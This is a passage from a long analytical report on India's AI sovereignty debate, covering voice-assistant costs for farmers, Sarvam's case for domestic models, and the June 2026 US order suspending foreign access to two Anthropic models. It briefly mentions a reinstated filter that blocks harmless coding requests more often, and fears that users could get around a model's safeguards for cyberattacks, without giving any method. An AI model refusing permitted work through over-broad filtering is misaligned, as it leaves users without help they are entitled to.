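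Nilekani could fairly cite this project in support of his side. It reached about ten times as many people as Amul has members, worked on any phone that can receive a text, and didn't require anyone in India to train a new foundation model. India's contribution was the rainfall data and the government's list of phone numbers.

A survey of FarmerChat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, produced higher figures than the monsoon project. About 60% of active users act on its advice and 91% feel more confident, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. But people who find an assistant useless stop using it, so a survey of active users will tend to overstate how useful it is.

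### ChatGPT, Claude and Indian income

City dwellers and programmers have taken up AI much faster, mostly through American products. Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University told the NCAER workshop that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in India, roughly one Indian in fourteen. India is also Claude's second-largest market, with 7.2% of worldwide use in September 2025 against 21.6% for the United States, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude's No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical*. Americans used it about thirteen times as much per person.

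Collis has tried to measure how much AI tools are worth to the people who use them. He offers users money to give up the tools for a month and sees how much they demand. If a student would refuse anything under ₹500, a month's use is worth at least that much to her, whatever she pays for it. His early estimates for India show substantial gains, and he finds that users get most of the value, rather than AI companies. This is better evidence of benefit than there is for any of the farm services. But these gains are not income, and Collis said that AI's effect on productivity was still hard to detect.

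Programming is more likely to produce income. About half of Claude use in India is technical, compared with about 30% worldwide, and Indians sell a lot of software. Anthropic says that the payments company CRED now delivers new features twice as fast, and that Emergent, whose product lets people build software by describing it, reached $25 million in annual recurring revenue in under five months. Anthropic is a supplier to these companies and chose to publish their successes, so these examples do not show what is usual. It has published the growth of its Indian revenue but not the amount, so India's share of its revenue can't be compared with India's share of use. ChatGPT's 100 million users include people who pay nothing, so that figure doesn't indicate revenue either.

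Indian companies spend little on AI. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, told Business Today that their spending was "perhaps tens of millions of dollars", and in the low hundreds of millions at best. He thought the potential market ran into tens of billions. Lightspeed has invested in Sarvam, so Mohapatra has an interest in describing a huge untapped market. His estimate of current spending is more believable because he has no obvious reason to understate it. In the same article, a consultant at BCG projected an Indian AI market of $17 billion by 2027, presumably using a much broader definition.

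Companies that spend little on AI may still gain a lot from it, because a cheap tool can be very useful. But low spending means that anyone hoping to make a living by selling AI to Indian companies currently has few customers with money to spend.

### The price of three minutes a day

The small cost of voice AI per person adds up to a large sum at national scale. At Sarvam's 2024 price of one rupee a minute, someone who talks to an assistant for three minutes a day costs the operator ₹1,095 a year. Serving 500 million people, about as many as use UPI, would cost ₹547.5 billion a year, more than five times the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

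Prices started at one rupee, so some customers would have paid more, but AI has generally become cheaper since. At a tenth of a rupee, each user would cost about ₹110 a year and all 500 million about ₹55 billion. The government would still need to spend eleven times its current budget for digital agriculture.

Existing services cost far less than this because people use them so rarely. Bharat-VISTAAR began with ₹1.5 billion, according to Tech Observer. At one rupee a minute, and with no other expenses, that would buy each of India's 140 million farmers less than 11 minutes a year. Digital Green puts the cost of FarmerChat at ₹33 per farmer per year, against ₹3,300 for advice in person, but ₹33 would pay for only about half an hour of Sarvam's voice service. Indians can probably afford an assistant they consult a few times a season. Nilekani and Bhojwani seemed to imagine in 2023 that half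 the adult population would talk to one every day, which would require much cheaper inference or someone willing to pay a very large bill.

### Phones and dialects

Smartphones are becoming harder to afford, partly because AI data centres have bought so many memory chips that phone makers must pay more for theirs. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC also forecasts that manufacturers will ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. These figures are worldwide, but India is likely to be affected more than most countries because so many people there buy cheap phones.

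Farmers can still make ordinary calls. Plivo says that most of Amul's members don't use smartphones, and Sarvam AI's *Agri & Rural Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, warns that rural users are often on slow 2G or 3G connections and that voice may be the only thing that works for them. MahaVISTAAR's app lets farmers send a photograph of a curling cotton leaf, but a caller has to describe the leaf, and the software has to understand the description.

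Supporting Telugu or Hindi is harder than it sounds. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) reports that Prasanta Ghosh, who leads a project to record Indian speech, found that the Telugu of Visakhapatnam differs noticeably from that of Guntur or Nalgonda. Many speakers also switch languages mid-sentence. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, members of the Ho tribe cook the flowers of a tree they call hari ba. When someone asked an AI model for the recipe, it treated the name as a spelling mistake and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. Agri Times reported that Bharat-VISTAAR's first phase offered only Hindi and English. This avoided most of these problems but excluded many of the people the service was for.

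Bad farm advice can do great harm, unlike a bad recipe. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, by Suresh Babu and Ramadugo, describes a Telugu voice agent for farmers, much like the cotton farmer's advice line. The paper identifies accurate speech recognition, local terms and natural conversation as key to the agent's development.

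## Why does Vivek Raghavan say India must build its own models, compute and talent?

Sarvam sells software that understands spoken Telugu, but language is not Raghavan's main reason for wanting Indian models. He thinks AI is too important for India to get only from abroad. He has argued this in a column, several interviews and at least two speeches, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will underlie national security and public services, so India cannot do without it.
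2. Indians cannot count on access to foreign models, because the governments and companies that control them may withdraw it.
3. When Indians only use foreign platforms, the platforms' owners collect the data and experience that make models better.
4. Engineers learn to train models only by training them.

He concludes that India should train its own models now, "even if we are lagging behind" the Americans and Chinese.

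### Why not just use other people's models?

Sarvam's founders have widened their claim about AI's importance over time. In *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem* (August 2025), Raghavan described foundation models as infrastructure for education, government, finance and science. In September 2026 Kumar added defence against rogue actors who might exploit powerful AI, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that by November Sarvam was planning a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity, biological molecules and industrial 3D printing.

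The claim about access became much easier to make after the June order, when Kumar warned against mistaking access to AI for ownership of it. Raghavan had earlier worried more about low prices, which he called dumping. Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity's Entry Puts India's Tech Sovereignty at Risk* summarised a report by the brokerage firm Bernstein that gave examples. Perplexity had given the mobile operator Airtel's customers a free year of its premium service, and OpenAI was selling a ChatGPT plan in India for ₹399 a month. If such offers drove Indian developers out of the market, users would have no domestic alternative when prices rose. But for prices to rise, foreign suppliers would also have to stop undercutting each other, and so far they have not.

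Raghavan explained the claim about data at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. When someone in India asks an AI system a question, he said, the data leaves the country and a foreign company trains on it. The company's model improves, so more people use it and supply more data. He had described the same problem for Indian models in February, saying in Business Today's *Sarvam AI's Vivek Raghavan says Big Tech dumping free models* (2026) that those with few users will not improve fast enough to stay competitive.

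His claim about skill is the oldest of these. He said in BW Businessworld's *Making GenAI For India Scale* (2025) that India must understand AI "from the ground up", and he made much the same point at the New Delhi AI summit ten months later. Users of a published model get its parameters, but they do not learn how its developers chose the data or fixed a training run that was going wrong.

Only the claim about skill gives India a direct reason to train models. A country worried about losing access or about its data can download open-weight models and run them at home. Sarvam now sells this as a service. Token Factory, which it opened in the week of the Bengaluru speech, lets businesses use a choice of models on GPUs in India and pay by the token. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, counted six Chinese models among the eight on offer, and only one of Sarvam's own. Sarvam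 was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

Critics online accused the company of abandoning its mission. Kumar replied that it had not changed its motto and that selling tokens would help pay for building models. That is a reasonable business plan, but it shows that Indians can get much of what Raghavan wants, including data that stays in the country, from models that Chinese engineers trained.

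This has the same weakness as Nilekani's plan, since it depends on other people continuing to publish models. If they stopped, the downloaded models would slowly fall behind, and somebody in India would have to know how to train a replacement. Training models now would prepare India for that, which seems to be the best reason to build models that are worse than the ones it can download for free.

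### What he asks for

Raghavan wants models trained in India from the beginning. "Rule number one is they are built from scratch," he said of Sarvam's models in February, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He added that they didn't depend on anyone else's data. This rules out using synthetic data from American models, which Nilekani recommended in 2024. Synthetic data is a cheaper shortcut, but an engineer who uses it may need the American model again for the next version.

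He also wants the computers in India, for inference as well as training. "These tokens should run on our infrastructure first," he told Agarwal. Training takes a great deal of computing power for a few months, but inference needs it for as long as anyone uses the model. Sarvam had arranged long-term access to GPUs by June, and Raghavan expected to need more. His 2025 column also asked for domestic data storage, cheaper inference and edge computing, which means running small models on phones and other devices. A farmer with a poor connection might benefit more from a small model on her phone than from a larger one in a data centre.

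He told Agarwal he believed Sarvam, with just over 200 employees, already had the strongest AI team in the country. He now wanted "world-class talent" to take it further. The column had included a call for more hands-on teaching of generative AI. He seems to care little about credentials. He told Outlook Business in February that there was nothing special about a PhD, though he has one, and that some high-school students were already expert. He hoped Sarvam's success would persuade others that hard technology can come out of India, but said in the same interview, "We have not proven anything yet."

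Kumar told Business Today in March that Sarvam tracks what share of the knowledge needed to build a globally competitive language model it can develop in-house, and tries to make that share as large as possible. He preferred this measure of progress, which fits the emphasis on people, to revenue or valuation. The measure is sensible if training is insurance against losing foreign models, because Sarvam's engineers would then need to be able to train a competitive model again without foreign help.

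Kumar gave no figure for the share, and outsiders would find it hard to calculate one. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that the company curated the training data itself, did all the training in India, and worked on everything from the models' architecture to the low-level code that runs on the chips. But NVIDIA says that its engineers helped to build the models and that Sarvam trained them with NVIDIA's software libraries. Both accounts can be true, and a team may learn a lot while working with a supplier's engineers. The real test of how much Sarvam learned would be how much less help it needed with its next model.

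A foreign laboratory could also take away much of India's experience by hiring a handful of people, because the core group has only about 15. Publishing the models' parameters does not protect against this loss. India would need many more people who had done the work, some of them outside Sarvam.

### Is India becoming a "digital colony"?

In most of his speeches and interviews this year, Raghavan has called dependence on foreign AI a form of colonisation. In November he compared data to the cotton sent abroad under colonial rule, and the intelligence made from it to the cloth that came back. He added that Indians should not be proud of using ChatGPT so heavily.

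The comparison is right that a country can supply the raw material and gain little of the skill. It was people working in and around the cotton mills, not the farmers, who learned to build and run the machines. Bernstein similarly argues that when Indian start-ups build applications on foreign models, the models' owners end up with the data, the intellectual property and most of the money. As the models improve, they can also do more of what the applications were for. Bernstein cites experiments in which general-purpose models, given an industry's data and suitable prompts, rivalled specialist ones. If that happens widely, Nilekani may be wrong to expect the profits to go to the companies that apply AI. An Indian foundation model could also take profits from these start-ups, but the money would stay in the country.

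But India can export data and still use it, which it could not do with the cotton that went to Lancashire. The same recording of a farmer's question can train both an American model and an Indian one. Indian developers have no copy of what people type into ChatGPT, but they can collect their own data or use the open voice collection that Nilekani supports.

It is also unclear how much Indians' conversations are worth. Raghavan says Indians pay for tokens and then "double-pay" with their data. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that criminals sell stolen collections of prompts and responses for about $1,000 a terabyte, which is very little for so much text. The price of stolen data is a poor guide to what it is worth to a company training a model, but nobody in this debate has offered a better estimate.

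Not all data that leaves India is used for training. Some providers offer settings under which they promise to keep no customer data. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan mention a report by the security company Dragos that some providers had failed to honour such settings, so Raghavan has grounds for distrust. But keeping the machines in India would not remove the problem, because an Indian provider can also lose data. The two writers say India has no mature security standard for such companies.

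Imported AI competes with some Indian workers, as imported cloth competed with Indian weavers, but it is also a tool for others, including the programmers who account for about half of Claude's use in the country. Indians under British rule had little say over trade policy. Although India now depends on foreign AI, its government can require companies to keep data in India or choose Indian suppliers for its own services. Bernstein recommends both measures.

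### The case for a few champions

Raghavan wants patient capital to go to only a handful of "national champions" because training a large model has a high minimum cost. A modest budget divided among a hundred companies might pay for a hundred small models but no large one. Bernstein puts private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 at about $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and $11 billion in India. It also notes that developers have to keep retraining their models, so a single large grant would not be enough.

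Bernstein, however, forecasts that a few global models will dominate, with little room for many domestic ones, which makes the proposal look riskier. A government that backed three or four companies would be betting that at least one could survive in such a market. It would probably choose companies that are already well known, making it harder for a better team to start later. In the June interview, Raghavan did not say how India should choose its champions or when it should stop supporting one that failed.

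Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object that subsidising selected companies cannot create an industry. They want India to make room for large numbers of experiments in chips, security and data as well as models, though many will fail. They cite ThePrint's analysis of subsidised computing under the IndiaAI Mission, which found that about 83% of the committed money had gone to companies building foundation models and 0.8% to researchers and students. Some researchers received a subsidy of ₹18.

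Raghavan's own argument gives him a reason to worry about those figures. If people learn to train models only by training them, few will learn in a country that reserves most of its cheap computing for a handful of companies. He told the February summit that he would love to see many others build world-class models in India. He could reconcile this with his June proposal by asking for champions to train the largest models and separate computing for universities and small companies, but he mentions only the champions in the interview.

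Bordoloi, who broadly defends Sarvam's Token Factory service, complained that public money was in effect subsidising GPUs that mostly run Chinese models. Raghavan says private investors paid for all the chips behind the service. If so, the complaint about GPUs is mistaken, but government support did help build the reputation and skills that Sarvam now uses to sell the service. A company with private shareholders will sell whatever its customers want, so a government that wants something else in return for its help should say so in advance.

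*Trump, Anthropic and the Lesson for India* (Arun, 2026) proposed a state-owned AI company instead. Ministers could direct such a company more easily, but India would rely on even fewer teams, and the company might struggle to pay the salaries AI researchers can get elsewhere.

### Chips, money and the lag

Raghavan concedes that India will go on importing its chips, so it would still depend on foreign suppliers even if it built its own models. But chips already in Indian data centres would keep working if their maker's government banned further sales, whereas a foreign company can cut off access to its models within hours. A chip ban would therefore mainly delay India's next, larger model, which is less serious than losing an existing service.

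Raghavan wrote in his column that sovereign AI was "not about isolation". That leaves room for less ambitious protections, such as those an analyst named Gogia recommended in Business Today that same June. Gogia wanted organisations to make their AI systems portable between suppliers, keep a fallback for critical services, and write audit and exit rights into their contracts. A hospital could do all this without waiting for an Indian model. But exit rights are of little use if every alternative supplier is subject to the same foreign government.

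The objection about money is harder for him to answer. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Government of India's January 2026 Economic Survey, called pursuing scale for its own sake "neither efficient nor necessary" given the country's shortages of capital, computing and energy, and preferred a range of approaches for particular sectors. ThePrint's analysis put the computing subsidies committed to foundation-model builders at ₹10.58 billion, about twice the government's budget for digital agriculture this year.

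Sarvam can argue that building its own models has been cheap so far. Raghavan put the cost at $25–30 million, and the money has funded more than research. He said that by February Sarvam's systems were handling more than a million minutes of voice calls a day in 11 Indian languages, and that about 20 non-profits had used them for ten million minutes of calls in a single month. These figures measure use rather than benefit, but they show that a company can train models and apply them with the same staff.

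But later models will cost more. If, as Raghavan says, every technical lead is temporary, each model India trains will be useful only for a time, and the country must keep paying for the next one. By November Sarvam was planning a model almost ten times as large as its biggest so far. Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, described the June funding as tiny by the standards of frontier AI. The interviews give no total for the extra investment Raghavan wants, so his plan is difficult to compare with other uses of the money.

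Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, argues that India does not have to build the best models as long as nobody can switch off the ones it uses. This is persuasive for the cotton farmer's advice line, because a mediocre model that works is more useful than a good one that has been switched off. But falling behind the best models does far more harm in cybersecurity, one of the uses for which Sarvam's founders say India most needs its own AI.

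A domestic model also protects only people who are ready to use it. ThePrint's *Why aren't Reliance, Tata, Infosys using Sarvam yet?* argued after the June order that an Indian model means nothing if nobody builds on it. Infosys does use Sarvam's voice agents, according to NVIDIA, but the general point is sound, because a bank that had never tested Sarvam's model could not safely switch to it on the day it lost access to a foreign one.

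Raghavan agrees, which is why he wants the government to buy early. Regulation may also help him. Hemant Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner, told Business Today that rules for banks often require local models, data and hosting, but that large companies still make suppliers compete in technical trials. An official order to buy Indian AI would bring Sarvam more users, but it could also leave them with a worse service and reduce the pressure on Sarvam to improve.

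### What Nilekani and Raghavan agree on

The two men's shopping lists overlap a good deal:

- More computing in India, which Nilekani would fund ahead of models and Raghavan alongside them.
- AI that works in Indian languages. Raghavan said in Bengaluru that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and Nilekani's open voice data serves the same end.
- Voice as the main way in. Raghavan included it among four conditions for widespread use, and Nilekani considers it the only practical way to reach everyone.
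- Low prices. Like Nilekani, Raghavan wants much cheaper inference, and he talks of delivering AI "at India scale at India cost".

They define success in similar terms. Raghavan told Outlook Business that Sarvam would have succeeded when every citizen could get any service through a simple interface, and that his goal was not financial. In his 2025 column, he wanted Indian developers to build a wide range of use cases.

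Lowering the price of AI in Indian languages may require some work on the models themselves. Before training a model, developers set the rules for splitting text into tokens. If they design those rules mainly for English, the model may split a Telugu word into several tokens but an English word into only one or two. Customers pay by the token, so a Telugu speaker pays more to ask the same question. A column in Business Today, which also approved of Nilekani's use-case view, called this a "tokenisation tax" and credited Sarvam and another Indian company with removing it. Foreign developers can change their rules too, but they have less reason to do so quickly for languages that bring in little revenue.

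Token Factory narrows the disagreement further. Nilekani would presumably be happy for the farmer's advice line to use whichever model on Sarvam's list answers best in Telugu, and to switch when a better one appears. Raghavan would sell the line's operator the same model, but spend some of the proceeds on training another Indian one, even if the Chinese models on the list were better, because he thinks Indians need practice training models.

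## Can India be cut off from foreign AI models, and would its own models help?

In June 2026 the US government cut India off from two foreign AI models for a little under three weeks, and it could do so again with as little notice. Models running on Indian machines would have kept working, whether Indians or foreigners had trained them. The order is therefore a stronger argument for having such machines, and people who can run them, than for training a large model in India. The case for training depends more on whether foreign companies keep publishing good open-weight models.

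### From launch to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to any customer, at double the price of the company's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software against attack.

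The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, nearly 3 am on Saturday in India. Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and misuse it for cyberattacks, so they barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on.

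In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

The US government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This step gave Indians no access. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

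Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic says it stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. The company also promised US officials earlier access to future models so that they could test them before release. Officials who dislike a model may now be able to stop it before any foreigner has used it. That would be less disruptive than a recall, but harder for India to notice or contest.

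### What Indians lost

Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days when the order came, so hardly anyone could have become dependent on it. Analysts told Business Today that existing projects were unlikely to suffer, because most Indian IT companies were still running pilots and had more than one supplier. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) also worked with OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The Next Web described TCS's new Anthropic partnership as "in limbo", but TCS could still train its staff on Opus 4.8.

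The executives NDTV interviewed were more alarmed. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said that Indian teams had lost frontier models overnight "with no warning and no recourse". But no one in the story named a service that had stopped working, and a security company may gain from customers' anxiety.

The effect on Indian government agencies is harder to determine. The Wire noted a report from early June that India had joined the countries with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5. *Project Glasswing*, a summary by Vajiram & Ravi for civil-service candidates, lists CERT-In, which handles cybersecurity incidents, and the national centre for cybercrime among the agencies that had access or were about to get it. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so these agencies should have been able to keep using the preview, losing only the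 upgrade to Mythos 5.

Indians had already waited longer for Mythos because of Anthropic's own caution. In April the company gave the model to a small group of organisations, judging it too dangerous to release more widely. Three Indian payments companies, including Razorpay and the owner of Paytm, pressed for access to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In late May Infosys and TCS still didn't have it. They were using another Claude model to prepare for Mythos-style attacks, ThePrint reported. Infosys was also working on patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software, and CERT-In was testing Aadhaar.

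The Indian government raised the June order with Washington. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said the Americans had told him that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Jacob Helberg, the American official he had met, was vaguer in public, describing a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and saying the talks were too sensitive to discuss, according to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*.

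The assurance seems to have been verbal, and Indians still had no access to either model on the day Krishnan announced it. It also covers only technology that India has already received. Krishnan did not seem ready to rely on it, since he told the same reporters that a country needs at least three or four trusted suppliers of important technologies.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A year earlier, an Indian company had lost access to much more ordinary software. Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara's staff could not open their email or the company data they needed for work. The company turned to an Indian firm, Rediff, for email, according to Hydrocarbon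 Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that the suspension broke its contract, that it had paid for its licences in full, and that European sanctions gave Microsoft no right under Indian law to withhold its data. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July, and Nayara withdrew its petition. The judge said the company could return to court if it had further trouble. He did not rule on whether Microsoft had been within its rights, so the case set no precedent for other Indian companies in this position.

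Nayara's refinery also cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributed this to a storage shortage and shipowners wanting to end their contracts. Losing Microsoft was a smaller problem than the sanctions themselves.

In one way Nayara's loss was worse than anything the June order did to Indians, because the company lost its own records as well as a tool. Rediff could set up working email addresses for the staff within days, but it could not restore their old messages. A promise from Washington would not have helped, because the supplier, though American, was applying European rules.

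### Four dependencies and three protections

Indian users of AI can depend on foreigners for four things:

- **Hosted models**, which run on the supplier's machines, as Fable 5 does.
- **Cloud services**, such as storage, email and rented computing.
- **Chips**, which India imports.
- **New open-weight releases**, which keep a downloaded model from going out of date.

The table shows how well three protections would work if India lost each of these.

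| What India loses | Several foreign suppliers | Open-weight models run in India | A domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Good, unless one government restricts them all | Good for everyday work | Good for everyday work, if it runs in India |
| Cloud services | Fair, if the data is backed up elsewhere | Protects AI services only | Protects AI services only |
| New chips | Poor | Buys time | Buys time, but training stalls |
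| New open-weight releases | Fair, if others keep publishing | Buys time | Good, if Indians can keep up |

**Hosted models.** Having several suppliers worked well when Fable 5 was cut off in June, because OpenAI's existing models were still available. But in the same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the US government, at the administration's request, Wingrove and Metz reported. A customer using both OpenAI and Fable 5's maker was therefore exposed to the same government through both suppliers. Mistral, a French company, would have been a better second supplier for reducing that risk. Buying one model through several cloud companies gives no protection, since Fable 5 also disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

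An open-weight model run in India gives firmer protection because no foreign government can switch it off. Such models still trail the best closed ones, which is why the table refers to "everyday work". A domestic model gives the same protection only if it runs on machines in India, and only for tasks it does well enough.

**Cloud services.** At a conference in May, Sandeep Shukla, who directs a technology institute in Hyderabad, cited an estimate that 60 to 70% of the Indian government's data is on international servers, according to ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026). Using a second cloud company helps if the customer already keeps a copy of its data there. It may not help against sanctions, because Microsoft's main competitors also do business in Europe and might well also suspend service to a customer like Nayara.

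An open-weight or Indian model would not have given Nayara access to its email or records. It could have kept an AI service running if an Indian company ran the machines, but Nayara would have lost even a Sarvam model if it was hosted on Microsoft's cloud.

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so buying from two of them gives India little protection against the US government. In January 2025 the US issued a rule requiring licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Hogan Lovells reports that four months later the government said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. India escaped those limits because American policy changed, and it could change back.

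Either kind of model would keep working for a while under a chip ban, because the chips already in India would keep running. But a ban would hurt Raghavan's plan more, because it requires chips for training, which a company that downloads its models doesn't need.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, Indians could turn to American or French ones, though these might not be as good. They could also keep using the copies already in India for a while. To replace those copies without foreign consent, India would have to train its own model, and that would work only if Sarvam or a similar company could make one good enough.

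### A bank on the morning of 13 June

Suppose a bank in Pune had switched to Fable 5 that week for checking the documents in loan applications and helping its programmers write code. Both jobs would have stopped at about 4:20 a.m. Indian time on Saturday.

The quickest remedy was to go back to Opus 4.8, which came from the same supplier at half the price. The bank might well have been using it until Tuesday. Greenberg Traurig advised that companies may need to check their promises to customers, data rules, testing procedures and industry regulations before switching models. The programmers could probably have had Opus 4.8 by Monday. But if the bank had never used a model before, it might have needed weeks to test it for a role in loan decisions, and Fable 5 would have been back by then.

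**Contracts with several foreign suppliers** would have let the bank switch to another model that Saturday, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To switch quickly, the bank would have needed software between its own systems and the models that let it change suppliers with a setting. HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026) predicted that Indian IT companies would build such software for their clients. The bank would also have had to test the second model in advance. An order against every American supplier would have left it with no replacement unless it also had a contract with a non-American one, such as Mistral.

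**An open-weight model in an Indian data centre** would have kept checking loan documents all weekend. Keeping one idle for emergencies would be expensive, since the bank would have to pay for the GPUs and for people who understood them. It would have been more sensible to use the model for loan documents every day and keep Fable 5 for difficult programming. The bank would then have lost only some of the AI help its programmers used, and for less than three weeks.

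**A domestic model** would have served much the same purpose in June as a Chinese one. The bank can download either Sarvam-105B or a Chinese model, so the better backup would have been whichever checked the documents better. Sarvam's might have been better with papers in Indian languages, and a regulator might have preferred an Indian supplier. Sarvam could also train a successor that no foreigner could withhold, but the bank would have had to wait for it.

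The bank would have lost almost nothing in cybersecurity. Fable 5 passed sensitive security questions to Opus 4.8, so the bank was already getting the older model's answers before the order. To look for vulnerabilities in its own software, it would have wanted Mythos 5, which required an invitation from Anthropic and, after 12 June, the consent of the US government. None of the three protections would have provided an equivalent to Mythos 5.

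### Will good open-weight models keep coming?

An Indian company that runs Chinese open-weight models in India still needs Chinese companies to keep publishing them, which the US government can affect. Chinese developers have been using American chips they could not import by renting them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have required a US licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Commerce Department said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits.

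The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). That delay might help Sarvam, because Sarvam's models would take longer to look out of date.

The same rule requires licences for exporting advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on. India is not one of the five, but an Indian data centre that rented a lot of computing power to a Chinese developer would come under the licence requirement. An Indian company that runs a downloaded Chinese model for Indian customers apparently would not, since the rule concerns who receives the computing power, not who trained the model.

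American sanctions could be a bigger problem. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy one of Anthropic's models, but defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Chinese government rejected the accusation in a statement about American threats of investigations and sanctions, which CSET translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot, copies of its models in India would still work, but an Indian bank with American customers might stop using them to be safe.

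Publishers may also stop for commercial reasons. At the May conference Amit Shukla, a cyber-diplomacy official at India's foreign ministry who was speaking for himself, said it made no sense for companies to spend billions on a model and then give it away. He expected the development of open models to "plateau very soon", ThePrint reported. It had not plateaued by December, but his reasoning is plausible, and India would most need a model of its own if that happened. He thought India could develop AI jointly with several other countries rather than build everything at home, as long as nobody could switch it off without India's consent.

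### Could it happen again, for longer?

The US government probably won't do this often. It wants the world to use American AI, and the June order cost an American company business. Americans also lost access to both models, and they complained at once. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Pressure at home may have helped end the order within three weeks.

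But Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, the government could cut off only foreigners next time, and Americans would have much less reason to object. Officials also let American organisations back in first when they relaxed the order on 26 June.

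Foreigners could also fall behind without any government order if American companies stopped selling their best models. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it may slow down or hold back.

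If the companies did keep such models to themselves, American customers would be no better off than Indian ones. Krishnan's assurance would not apply, because India would have no access to lose. Neither a downloaded model nor one of Sarvam's would come close to matching the withheld models. Most of the uses Nilekani has in mind would be little affected. But CERT-In, which has to protect Aadhaar, would probably have to ask for private access, as the payments companies did in April, and whether it got access would depend on Anthropic or OpenAI and on the US government.

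## How good are the models Sarvam has built?

Sarvam-105B is a cheap and competent model. From its release, it was good at mathematics, poor at practical programming and prone to guessing. In spring 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it trailed foreign models of similar size and was far behind the best ones. Sarvam's own tests of a new version, released in November, show a large improvement and put it level with one of Google's low-cost models. The new version is probably good enough for the cotton farmer's advice line and for much of a bank's paperwork, but not for finding security flaws in the bank's software.

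### How Sarvam made them

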